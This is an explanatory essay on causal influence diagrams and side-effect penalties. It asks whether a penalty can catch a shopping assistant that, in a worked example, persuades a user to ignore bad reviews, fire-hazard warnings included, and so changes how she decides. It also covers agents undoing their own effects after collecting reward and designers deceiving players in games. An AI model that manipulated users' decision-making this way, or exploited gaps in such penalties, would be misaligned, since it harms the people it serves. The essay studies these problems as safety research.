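# Modelling human decision rules as mechanisms or as variables when penalizing influence on people

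## Influence diagrams, decision rules and side-effect penalties

A side-effect penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers its reward when its actions disturb parts of the world unrelated to its task. Researchers devised such penalties with physical damage in mind, and the standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. Agents that advise, recommend or sell can also have side effects on people, by changing what they believe and sometimes how they decide. Whether a penalty applies to these changes depends on how the designer has modelled the person.

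Suppose a shopping assistant program shows a shopper one review of each product and earns a reward when she buys. Half of all reviews are good. She buys after eight in ten good reviews and two in ten bad ones, so she buys half the time. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The assistant could hide the bad reviews, and she would then buy eight times in ten. It could also leave the reviews alone and persuade her, over some weeks of chat, that people who write bad reviews are cranks, so that she buys eight times in ten whatever she reads. Sales are the same either way. But hiding reviews changes only what she sees, and she will still usually decline to buy if she reads a bad review somewhere else. Persuading her changes how she decides, so she will also disregard bad reviews in other shops, including those that warn of a fire hazard.

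Can a side-effect penalty detect influence on how a person decides if the designer has modelled that person's decision rule as fixed, or must the rule be a variable in the model? And which changes to the rule should the penalty cover, given that people also change how they decide when they learn something true?

### Causal graphs and the three kinds of node

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines a causal graph as a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents, or direct causes, are the variables whose arrows point straight into it. Intervening on a variable can affect the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. For the shopper, an arrow runs from the review to the purchase, so changing the review changes what she buys, but forcing a purchase doesn't change the review.

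Arrows show which variables depend on which, but not how strongly. Each variable therefore also needs a conditional distribution, written P(x | pa), which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. *Causality a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses the example of a lawn sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and does so 30% of the time when it is off. Multiplying the distributions along the arrows gives the probability of any combination of outcomes. The probability of green grass with the sprinkler on is 30%, and with it off 21%, so the grass is green 51% of the time.

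A structural equation expresses the same dependence as a deterministic function. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues make each variable a function of its parents and one exogenous variable, which supplies all the randomness and represents whatever the model leaves out. The shopper's exogenous variable could be a roll of a ten-sided die: after a good review she buys on a roll of 1 to 8, and after a bad one on a roll of 1 or 2. Unlike the probabilities alone, the equation also determines what she would have done on the same roll with a different review. On a roll of 5, she buys if the review is good but would have declined if it had been bad. A mechanism is the rule that determines how a variable depends on its direct causes, whether the designer writes it as a distribution or an equation.

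A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with chance, decision and utility nodes. Chance nodes describe the environment, decision nodes mark the points where an agent chooses, and utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use these diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to analyse whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly.

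Decision nodes also differ from other nodes in having no mechanism until the agent supplies one. The designer specifies how the environment behaves but not how the agent decides. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) likewise gives structural equations for every variable that has parents, except the decisions.

It therefore matters which type of node represents a person. Everitt and colleagues (2021) draw a content recommender whose posts influence a user's opinion, with posts and opinion together influencing clicks. Only the recommender makes a decision in that diagram. The user's opinion is an ordinary node with a fixed function, and the user's clicks are the recommender's utility. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts humans as agents because people usually adapt their behaviour once they know that their actions have different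 consequences. It adds that humans may be close to perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". A designer can therefore draw the shopper's purchase as a chance node, a part of the environment that reacts in a fixed way, or as the decision of a second agent with her own aims. Both diagrams contain a distribution over purchases given the review, but they differ in where that distribution comes from and what could change it.

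### The decision rule

When the purchase is a decision, the distribution that leads to it is a decision rule. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, define a decision rule as a conditional distribution over the available choices given the values of the decision's parents. Put less formally, it is a function that takes what the decision-maker observes and returns a probability for each choice. The shopper's rule fits in two rows:

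| Review she reads | Probability that she buys | Probability that she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A rule is pure if every entry is 0 or 1. Some work on influence diagrams allows only pure rules. In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), for example, a decision-maker picks exactly one alternative for each state of information. This restriction suits the search for an optimal plan, but it poorly describes a real shopper who sometimes buys the badly reviewed kettle anyway.

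Write P(r) for the probability of review r and π(buy | r) for the entry in the rule. Her overall probability of buying is then

P(buy) = P(good) · π(buy | good) + P(bad) · π(buy | bad) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Hiding the bad reviews raises P(good) from 0.5 to 1 and leaves π unchanged. The weeks of chat leave P(good) at 0.5 and raise π(buy | bad) from 0.2 to 0.8. In both cases she buys with probability 0.8, so sales figures alone cannot distinguish them. Records that pair each purchase with its review would reveal the chat, because purchases after bad reviews would jump. They would help less with the hidden reviews, because she would read only good ones and the records would contain no evidence of whether π(buy | bad) had changed.

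### Fixing a value and replacing a dependence

A hard intervention sets a variable to a value and cuts the arrows into it. Turning the sprinkler on by hand replaces "on 30% of the time" with "always on", and the grass still responds to the sprinkler as before. A soft intervention replaces the variable's distribution with another one, which may still be random and depend on the variable's parents. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI weather reporter receives temperature readings with a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5, then receives readings from hotter countries with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. This changes the distribution the readings come from without fixing the value of any reading. Hammond and colleagues note that hard interventions are the special case of soft ones in which the new distribution puts all its weight on a single value.

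Definitions of a soft intervention differ on whether it can change a variable's parents, which matters when the variable is a person's decision. In the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a soft intervention replaces the function but keeps the same parents. Hammond and colleagues also let it add or remove parents. If an assistant gets the shopper into the habit of watching a countdown clock beside the price, only the wider definition covers the change, because her purchases now depend on the clock, which previously had no arrow into them.

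Both hard and soft interventions can leave a person's decision rule unchanged. If the assistant raises the share of good reviews from 50% to 90%, the intervention on the review is soft, and the shopper's purchases rise to 74% under the same decision rule. If the assistant places the order itself without asking, the intervention on the purchase is hard, and it overrides her rule on that occasion without changing it. To tell whether an intervention changes the person, we need to know what it acts on and whether its effect outlasts the occasion. Kenton and colleagues explain that an intervention on an ordinary variable changes its value after all the mechanisms are settled, so the mechanisms don't change. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) offers a test that separates a change to the state of a process from a change to its parameters.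 After a change of state, the same conditions still yield the same distribution of outcomes as before, but after a change of parameters they no longer do. For the shopper, this means checking whether she still buys two times in ten when shown a bad review a month later.

In the textbook definitions, the person who intervenes is outside the graph. The assistant is a decision node inside it, so arrows must represent its influence. An ordinary influence diagram can show an arrow from the assistant to the review, but not to the shopper's rule, because the rule has no node. To draw that arrow, the designer has to add a mechanism variable, a node whose value is the rule itself. Heckerman and Shachter did much the same for uncertain variables in the 1990s, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*.

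### Baseline, deviation and what the state leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that an objective covering only one task implies indifference to everything else, so an agent will accept a large disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. A designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but could not list everything else the agent might disrupt. This is the motivation for penalizing change in general.

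Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state with which the designer compares the actual one. The deviation measure is the way of counting the difference between them. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s the state the agent has brought about, s′ the baseline state, d the deviation measure and β a weight. The weight has to sort intended effects from unintended ones. An agent that walks through a vase saves a few seconds, and a moderate β makes this not worth its while. An agent that has to make an omelette earns a large reward for breaking eggs, and the same β lets it go ahead. The shopping assistant is an awkward case for this device, since changing how she decides is no accident on the way to the sale. It produces sales,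 and a β low enough to permit the eggs may permit this too.

Each baseline creates its own incentives. If the designer compares the world with its starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause, so it gains by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that takes a dish off a sushi conveyor before a hungry customer can eat it. An assistant under that baseline would have a reason to keep the shopper's tastes from developing on their own. If the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing, natural change is not penalized, but the agent may undo its own work after collecting the reward, for example by talking the shopper into returning the goods. A third option compares each action with doing nothing on that one step. This removes the motive to undo, but the designer must simulate both branches forward because some effects, such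 as those of persuasion over several weeks, arrive late. Doing nothing can also be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

Deviation measures range from a simple distance between two states to measures of lost options, such as relative reachability, which averages how much harder it has become to reach other states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), on agents that use software tools, still describes side-effect avoidance in reinforcement learning as a penalty on making states unreachable. All these measures compare states, so they depend on what the designer includes in the state. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan can make the environment constant or constantly changing,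 depending on the representation. Lindner and colleagues repeat earlier advice from Armstrong and Levinstein to keep the features coarse, so that an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop works with broad aggregates and does not model each customer. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means that the state includes stock and sales totals and not how any particular shopper weighs a bad review.

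The literature has no settled name for an effect that falls into this gap. Ashton (2022) complained that even "side effect" has no settled meaning, and that the research was preoccupied with the safety of vases. As a working definition, a structural side effect is a mechanism change that the designer did not intend, where a mechanism change makes some variable respond differently to its direct causes. The shopper who no longer heeds bad reviews is an example, whereas a broken vase is an unintended change of state. The agent may still seek the mechanism change as a means to its reward, a tendency that researchers call an instrumental control incentive. The change need not be bad, since a shopper who learns to spot fake reviews also has a new decision rule.

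A serious objection to separating structural side effects from changes of state is that every structural side effect is also a change of state. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022), a mechanism has to depend on the state, because the present state of the world determines what happens next. The shopper's habits are somewhere in her brain, so a complete description of the state would include them. This seems right as physics, but designers do not write complete descriptions. Krakovna and colleagues, like most of the field, use a fixed transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action. In such a model, the shopper can come to respond differently only if some listed feature of the state changes. If the designer listed none that tracks her habits, her decision rule stays the same throughout the model's run, whatever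 the assistant tells her.

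## The decision rule as a mechanism variable

An ordinary influence diagram has no node for the shopper's decision rule. A mechanised graph adds one, along with a similar node for every other variable. Kenton and colleagues begin with an ordinary causal graph, whose nodes they call object-level variables because they represent things that happen in one episode, such as a review or a purchase. Each one gets exactly one additional parent, its mechanism variable, whose value is a complete conditional distribution. The review's mechanism is the distribution in which half of all reviews are good. The purchase's mechanism is the shopper's decision rule, so her whole two-row table becomes the value of a single node.

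Up to this point the new nodes change no predictions. When every mechanism has a value, the probability of any combination of outcomes is still a product,

P(v₁, …, vₙ | m₁, …, mₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ, mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the mechanism of variable i and paᵢ stands for the values of its object-level parents. The last step adds arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second would differ if somebody changed the first. Hammond and colleagues add these arrows because agents choose how to act in the light of how the rest of the world works, and a standard influence diagram doesn't show this. Arrows between mechanisms may form loops, as when two shops each set prices with an eye to the other's pricing policy. Arrows between object-level variables may not.

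Most parts of this approach come from earlier work. Dawid gave each object-level variable a parameter variable in *Influence diagrams for causal modelling and inference* (2002). According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not study the links. Koller and Milch (2003) worked out which decision rules in a game matter to which others, but left out the mechanisms of chance variables. Correa and Bareinboim (2020) used regime indicators, which correspond roughly to mechanism variables, to calculate the effects of soft interventions from observational data. Hammond and colleagues (2023) combined decision rules and chance mechanisms in one graph. Kenton and colleagues (2022) built on a draft of that work. They removed the labels that mark a node as a decision or a utility, because they wanted to find out by experiment which nodes should have them.

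Both groups drop the common assumption that mechanisms are independent of one another. The framework is still mostly theoretical. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) say its practical applications are limited, partly because researchers find causal models and game theory hard to use even separately.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

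The object-level graph is a chain from choice to position to utility. Three mechanisms are above it: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese odds q. The mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so its rule has only one row.

If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so it should go right. If somebody moves most of the cheese to the left, so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. In general, the advantage of choosing right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and negative when they are on opposite sides. On very bad ice, with p = 0.25 and the cheese still mostly on the right, the mouse should choose left because it will probably slip to the right. If the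 cheese has moved too, it should choose right.

The rule therefore responds to both p and q, so each gets an arrow into it. No arrows run the other way, because the ice and the cheese don't adjust to the mouse. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this kind of response. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

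The same kind of test distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and the mouse knows this. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Finding the cheese has no effects in the graph that could be cut in the same way, so Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels it a utility.

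Whether a system passes the test depends on how much of its history the modeller includes. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. The same is probably true of people. A model of one afternoon's shopping may show a fixed decision rule, while a model of a whole year would show one that adapts.

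### The rationality relation

An arrow into a decision rule shows that the rule depends on another mechanism, but not how. Hammond and colleagues specify the dependence with a rationality relation, the principle by which a decision-maker picks a rule given the other mechanisms. Formally, it is a set of pairs, each made up of a setting of the mechanisms that have arrows into the rule and a decision rule the decision-maker might adopt in that setting. Every setting must be paired with at least one rule and may be paired with several. If p = 0.5, for example, the mouse finds the cheese half the time whatever it does, so every rule is equally good. Kenton and colleagues avoid such ties by assuming that each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules.

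The usual choice is best response, under which the pair belongs to the relation exactly when

π ∈ argmax E[U | π′, all other mechanisms],

where the maximum is over all possible rules π′ and U is the agent's total utility. But the relation need not describe a perfect reasoner. Hammond and colleagues also allow one that accepts any rule within a small margin ε of the best, and even one for an agent that chooses at random. When the agent is a human being, this is where the designer's assumptions about psychology enter the model.

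They apply the relation to a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system takes her education as input, but not her temperament. A job adds 5 to her payoff, and university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The worker's best rule depends on the system's rule and vice versa, so the arrows between them form a loop, and more than one pair of rules satisfies both relations. In one, nobody goes to university and the system hires everybody, which gives the worker 5. In another, everybody goes and the system hires only graduates, which gives her 3.5 on average.

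The choice of relation also affects which arrows the graph needs. Under plain best response, the share of hard workers in the population affects the worker's rule, although it should not, because she knows her own temperament. If lazy workers never occur, the row of the rule for lazy workers can contain anything without making the rule any worse, so the set of best rules becomes larger. A stricter relation, which requires a good choice even in situations that never arise, removes the arrow from the population share to her rule. Similarly, when the shopper's assistant hides every bad review, best response alone no longer determines what she would do if she read one.

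### Interventions before and after agents choose their rules

Decision rules respond to other mechanisms, so the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if the agents know about it at that point and post-policy if they don't. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, and a post-policy intervention acts on an object-level variable.

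Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining that they put the mouse in the grid many times and let it adapt only on the basis of earlier rounds. Intervening on the cheese mechanism changes the odds in every round. If q becomes 0.1 permanently, the mouse learns to go left and finds the cheese with probability 0.7. Intervening on an object-level variable changes a single round after the mouse has finished learning. If the experimenter uses the new odds in that round only, the mouse goes right as usual and finds the cheese with probability 0.3. Measuring a mechanism's value also takes many rounds, strictly speaking infinitely many.

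In the job market, suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, so that a degree reveals nothing about the worker. If the hiring system takes the lottery into account, its best rule is to hire everybody, and the average worker gets 4.25. Suppose instead that the system doesn't take the lottery into account and keeps following a rule under which nobody chose to go to university and any graduate would be rejected. With the same payoffs, the half who lose the lottery get 5 each, the half who win it get −1.5 on average, and the overall average is 1.75. The players move in the same order in both cases. Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction concerns what information agents have when they choose their rules.

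Some agents may know about a change while others don't. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework so that each agent sees its own subset of the interventions. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners serve two years if both defect and one year if both cooperate. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting is the best choice for each, so they serve four years in total. A designer then tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate, which makes cooperating a reasonable choice for her. If she picks between her two options at random while Bob still defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years, whether the offer is real or the designer withdraws it before Bob chooses. If the designer withdraws it, he has deceived Alice, and her decision rule changes although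 the final payoffs are the same as the original ones.

### Four primitive interventions

Mishra and colleagues prove that any intervention in a causal game breaks down into four kinds of operation. The table shows each kind applied to the mouse.

| Primitive intervention | What it does | Example with the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an object-level variable | Replaces its distribution and, if desired, its parents | Put the mouse in the right-hand square |
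| Fix a mechanism variable | Replaces a chance variable's distribution, or the relation that produces a decision rule | Make the mouse go left in every round, whatever the odds |
| Add an object-level variable | Inserts a new node with its own distribution and arrows | Let the mouse smell where the cheese is before it chooses |
| Remove an object-level variable | Deletes a node and its arrows | Take the smell away again |

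The first operation is equivalent to the fourth followed by the third and is listed separately for convenience. Arranging the operations in sequence accommodates agents who know different things. After each batch of operations, the agents who will see no further changes choose their rules, which stay fixed while the next batch takes effect.

Fixing the mechanism variable of a decision is the closest equivalent to rewriting how a person decides. It replaces the relation through which she would have chosen a rule, so she may stop adapting to things that used to matter to her. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants a firm's hiring rule not to depend on the worker's rule. The designer could fix the hiring rule, for instance by making the firm reject every candidate. Mishra and colleagues consider this somewhat against the "spirit" of mechanism design, which aims for good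 outcomes without undermining an agent's ability to choose rationally. Alternatively, the designer could send every worker to university. Education then carries no information, so a rational firm has no reason to consider the worker's rule.

In the second case, an intervention on an object-level variable has removed an arrow between two mechanisms. Mishra and colleagues call this a mechanism-level side effect. The term refers only to a change in which mechanisms depend on which, so this is not a structural side effect, despite the similar name.

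### The arrow from an action to a rule

All four primitives come from outside the graph, whereas the shopping assistant acts from inside it, through messages that are ordinary object-level variables. Neither of the two main definitions allows an arrow from a message to the shopper's rule it changed, though a designer would want to draw one now that the rule has a node.

| Arrow | Kenton and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues |
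|---|---|---|
| Object-level variable to object-level variable | Allowed, without loops | Allowed, without loops |
| Mechanism to its own variable | Exactly one per variable | Exactly one per variable |
| Mechanism to another variable's decision rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mechanism to the mechanism of another variable that is not a decision | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Object-level variable to any mechanism | Not allowed | Not allowed |

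Kenton and colleagues build the restriction into their discovery algorithm, which accepts arrows only from one object-level variable to another, from one mechanism to another, or from a mechanism to its own variable. For each pair of nodes, the algorithm uses experiments that vary the first while holding every node outside the pair fixed. If the second changes in response, the algorithm records an arrow. If the experimenter varies the assistant's message and the shopper's rule changes, the algorithm records an arrow from message to rule, finds that it is not a permitted kind, and stops with an error.

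Hammond and colleagues' definition is stricter because it allows arrows into a mechanism only when that mechanism is a decision rule. The result therefore depends again on how the designer models the shopper's purchase. If her purchase is a chance node, nothing in the graph can influence how she responds to reviews. If it is a decision, the assistant's decision rule can influence hers, but the assistant's individual messages still cannot.

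An arrow from one rule to another represents a real kind of influence. Mishra and colleagues describe a game in which the first player earns 2 in the ordinary equilibrium. If the first player publicly commits to a different rule before play begins, it changes how the second player responds and earns 3. An assistant with a known policy of recommending only goods that pay it commission could affect a shopper's rule in the same way, probably by making her more sceptical. Such an arrow represents her adapting to the assistant's general policy, but it cannot represent a single conversation changing her mind about people who write bad reviews.

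The restriction follows because mechanisms are supposed to have their values before the episode starts, so an action in the episode comes too late to alter them. Without some such ordering, a graph can also become circular. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a reliable predictor. The predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if it expects the player to take only that box and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The player sees whether the million is there and then chooses. A contrary player could take the box alone exactly when it is empty, which would make every prediction wrong. In the graph, the prediction and the choice influence each other, which makes a loop.

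MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on the part of the player's decision rule that determines what she would do if she saw the million. They draw an arrow from her rule to the mechanism of the prediction. Hammond and colleagues' definition would exclude this arrow because the prediction is not a decision, but Kenton and colleagues' definition would allow it.

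The two levels are easy to confuse. Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified* (2021), studied agents whose actions a human can override. They drew the agent's policy as an ordinary decision node with an arrow into it from the override. Kenton and colleagues point out that a reader could think the agent sees the override before it acts. They redraw the arrow so that it runs from the override's mechanism to the agent's decision rule. In the new graph, the agent has adapted to how overrides generally work but cannot see whether one is about to happen.

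### Unrolling, marginalising and merging

A decision rule can respond to earlier events. Kenton and colleagues use this to derive a mechanised graph for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and observes the payout. The program learns from each payout, so the payout in one round affects its rule in the next.

They first unroll the process, giving each round its own choice, payout and mechanisms. The rule in round two receives arrows from the choice and payout in round one. The finished graph is not allowed to contain such arrows, which run from object-level variables to a mechanism. Here they cause no loop, because they all start from an earlier round.

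Next, they marginalise the choice and payout of round one, removing the two nodes and averaging over their possible values. The path from the payout odds through the actual payout to the later rule becomes a direct arrow from the odds to the rule. Suppose machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 30%. The program picks its first machine at random, stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. It will play A in round two if it tried A and won or tried B and lost, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. If A's payout rate falls to 20%, the probability drops to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The later rule still depends on the odds, but the graph no longer shows which machine the program tried first or whether it won.

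Finally, they merge the two rounds, so that the two rules become one node and the two sets of payout odds become another. Observing a merged node means observing its value in round two, and intervening on it means setting its value in both rounds. The result is a standard mechanised graph with an arrow from the payout odds to the rule. It omits any direct effect of the first rule on the second, such as habit, because Kenton and colleagues don't allow an arrow from a node to itself.

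This summary works well for a bandit, because what matters in the long run is that the program adapts to the odds, but it removes the information needed to penalize influence on a person. In the unrolled graph, an arrow can run from what the assistant told the shopper this week to how she decides next week, so a designer can ask how much that one act changed her. After marginalising and merging, only her general adaptation to the assistant's policy is left. A designer who wants to penalize the act therefore has to keep the time steps separate. But then her decision rule next week responds to events, as a belief or a mood does, and the designer could equally well draw it as an object-level variable whose mechanism is the way she learns.

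## One act of influence, modelled three ways

A campaign that wins a shopper's trust can appear in a causal graph as a new value of a variable or as a new decision rule, depending on what the designer includes. Suppose that a shopper reads one review before each purchase and that 80% of reviews are good. She buys with probability 0.9 after a good review and 0.1 after a bad one. Her shopping assistant then runs a campaign that makes her trust the brand, after which she buys with probability 0.9 whether the review is good or bad. (These figures replace the earlier ones. They are illustrative, and neither they nor the calculations based on them come from a published source.)

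Before the campaign she buys with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and afterwards with probability 0.90. The increase of 0.16 comes entirely from visits when she reads a bad review. Out of a hundred visits, twenty involve a bad review. She used to buy on two of those, and after the campaign she buys on eighteen. A designer could model this change in three ways.

| Model | What the graph contains | What the campaign changes | What stays the same |
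|---|---|---|---|
| Variable model | Review, trust, purchase | The value of trust, from 0 to 1 | How purchases depend on review and trust |
| Mechanism model | Review, purchase | The decision rule | The graph and the share of good reviews |
| Unrolled model | The campaign, and a review, a rule and a purchase for each day | The value of the next day's rule | How she applies a rule, and how campaigns affect rules |

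### Trust as a variable

In the variable model, trust is a node T with the values 0 and 1. T and the review E both have arrows into the purchase B, so the mechanism for B is a table with four rows.

| Review (E) | Trust (T) | Probability that she buys |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.1 |
| Good | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 1 | 0.9 |

The campaign is a hard intervention that sets T to 1. It changes which rows apply to her but none of the entries. In this model, she was already disposed to ignore bad reviews of a brand she trusted, and the campaign only made her trust this one. To predict the campaign's effect, the designer has to fill in the last two rows before she has ever trusted the brand, perhaps from the behaviour of other customers who trust it.

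### Trust left out

In the mechanism model, the designer leaves trust out. The graph has two nodes and one arrow, from review to purchase, and the buyer's decision rule has two rows. We can write the rule as a pair of numbers, with the probability of buying after a good review first. The campaign changes it from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9).

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) formally defines a mechanism change as the replacement of the conditional distribution at a node while the causal graph stays the same, and this case fits that definition. The two entries of the new rule are equal, so the review no longer affects what she buys. Kenton and colleagues call an intervention with this result a structural mechanism intervention. They use it as an experimental tool, for example to make finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position, whereas here the assistant has done it to a customer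 while selling to her.

### The rule as a node

The unrolled model has a separate review, rule and purchase for each day. Each day's rule is a node R whose value is a pair of probabilities, such as (0.9, 0.1). The mechanism of the purchase never changes, because she always buys with the probability that the day's rule lists for the day's review. Monday's campaign has an arrow into Tuesday's rule, which is (0.9, 0.9) if the campaign took place and otherwise the same as Monday's rule.

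The mechanism of R describes how she learns, and the designer can make it more realistic. For example, a trusting shopper might have a one in ten chance each night of going back to her old rule permanently. After a week she would still trust the brand with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and would buy with probability 0.74 + 0.16 × 0.48, or about 0.82. The designer would have to add time to the two simpler models to represent this.

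### From a new rule to a new value

A designer can always turn a mechanism change into a value change by adding a node. Take a variable B with an old mechanism P₀(b | pa) and a new one P₁(b | pa). Add a node M with the values 0 and 1, draw an arrow from M to B, and give B the single mechanism

Q(b | pa, m) = Pₘ(b | pa).

The probability of an outcome is a product of factors. When M is 0, every factor is the same as in the old model, so every outcome has the same probability too. The same holds for the new model when M is 1. The mechanism Q is the same in both cases, and only the value of M differs. For the shopper, M is trust and Q is the four-row table.

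The argument works for any number of mechanisms. The node R in the unrolled model covers all of them, since its value can be any pair of probabilities.

*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016), which concerns learning causal graphs from several data sets, applies the same idea to data. In a drug trial, researchers can keep separate data sets for the treated and placebo groups and test whether the outcomes differ. Equivalently, they can pool the records, add a column for the treatment, and test whether the outcome depends on that column. The paper calls such a column a context variable and allows it to represent mechanism changes as well as hard interventions. It describes the boundary between the system and its context as "a choice of the modeler".

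The shop could likewise keep separate ledgers for before and after the campaign, or a single ledger with a column for the campaign. Purchases follow the reviews in one of the separate ledgers but not in the other. Patterns within either ledger cannot show that the campaign made this difference, because the campaign does not vary within either one. In the single ledger, purchases depend on the campaign column. If the assistant tossed a coin to decide which shoppers to target, the campaign must have caused the difference.

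### From a new value to a new rule

The reverse translation averages over a variable that the designer leaves out. Let τ be the probability that the shopper trusts the brand, and assume for now that trust doesn't affect which reviews she reads. Her two-row rule is then

P(buy | e) = Σₜ P(t) · P(buy | e, t),

which gives

P(buy | good) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 + τ × 0.9 = 0.9

P(buy | bad) = (1 − τ) × 0.1 + τ × 0.9 = 0.1 + 0.8τ.

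Before the campaign, τ is 0 and the rule is (0.9, 0.1). The campaign sets T to 1, so τ becomes 1 and the rule becomes (0.9, 0.9). The two-row rule has changed even though the four-row table is the same. This happens whenever a model omits a two-valued parent that affects its child, is independent of the other parents, and changes in distribution.

With τ at 0.5, the rule is (0.9, 0.5), and purchases average 0.82. Because trust is left out, the same rule would describe both a population in which half the shoppers trust the brand completely and one in which every shopper is half persuaded.

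The smaller model has to represent the campaign as a change of mechanism rather than a change of value. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that a designer can sum out a variable without losing any causal information about the others, provided that no intervention in the model acts on it. The campaign acts on trust, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and an argument from the same paper shows that the smaller model fails here. A hard intervention makes at least one variable constant, but after the campaign, reviews are still sometimes bad and the shopper still sometimes declines. The campaign isn't equivalent to doing nothing either, because purchases rise. Therefore, no setting of the review or the purchase can reproduce it.

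Leaving trust out does no harm for interventions on the review. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) proves that summing out one variable and setting another gives the same result in either order. If the assistant shows the shopper a bad review before the campaign, she buys with probability 0.1 in both models. Rubenstein and colleagues also show that a designer can drop a variable that has no effects in the model, even if interventions act on it. For example, if the shopper sends a thank-you note after each purchase and nothing depends on the note, the designer can omit it even if the assistant sometimes writes it for her. The designer cannot omit trust if the assistant intervenes on it, because the purchase depends on trust.

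The translation is less simple if trust also affects which reviews a shopper reads. Suppose that half of all shoppers trust the brand and read only good reviews, while the others read good reviews 60% of the time. Overall, 80% of the reviews read are still good. But only distrustful shoppers read bad ones, so in the records only 10% of bad reviews are followed by a purchase. If the assistant showed a bad review to a shopper picked at random, she would buy with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A designer who treated the recorded frequencies as a decision rule would greatly overestimate how much bad reviews deter the average shopper. Trust is a common cause of reading and buying here, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that leaving out a common cause generally makes the random influences on its effects dependent on each other.

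### The thermometer

Leaving out a variable can also change which of the remaining variables count as decisions. Kenton and colleagues show this by applying their discovery algorithm to an example with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a manufacturer builds from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. The labels the algorithm assigns depend on which variables the modeller includes.

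| Variables in the graph | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and reading only | – | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer only | Decision | Utility | – |

Suppose customers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the thermometer's designer knows this, she draws a different blueprint, and the factory follows it just as it followed the old one. In the full graph, the change of scale affects the blueprint's mechanism but not the thermometer's. The algorithm labels the blueprint a decision made to get a correct reading.

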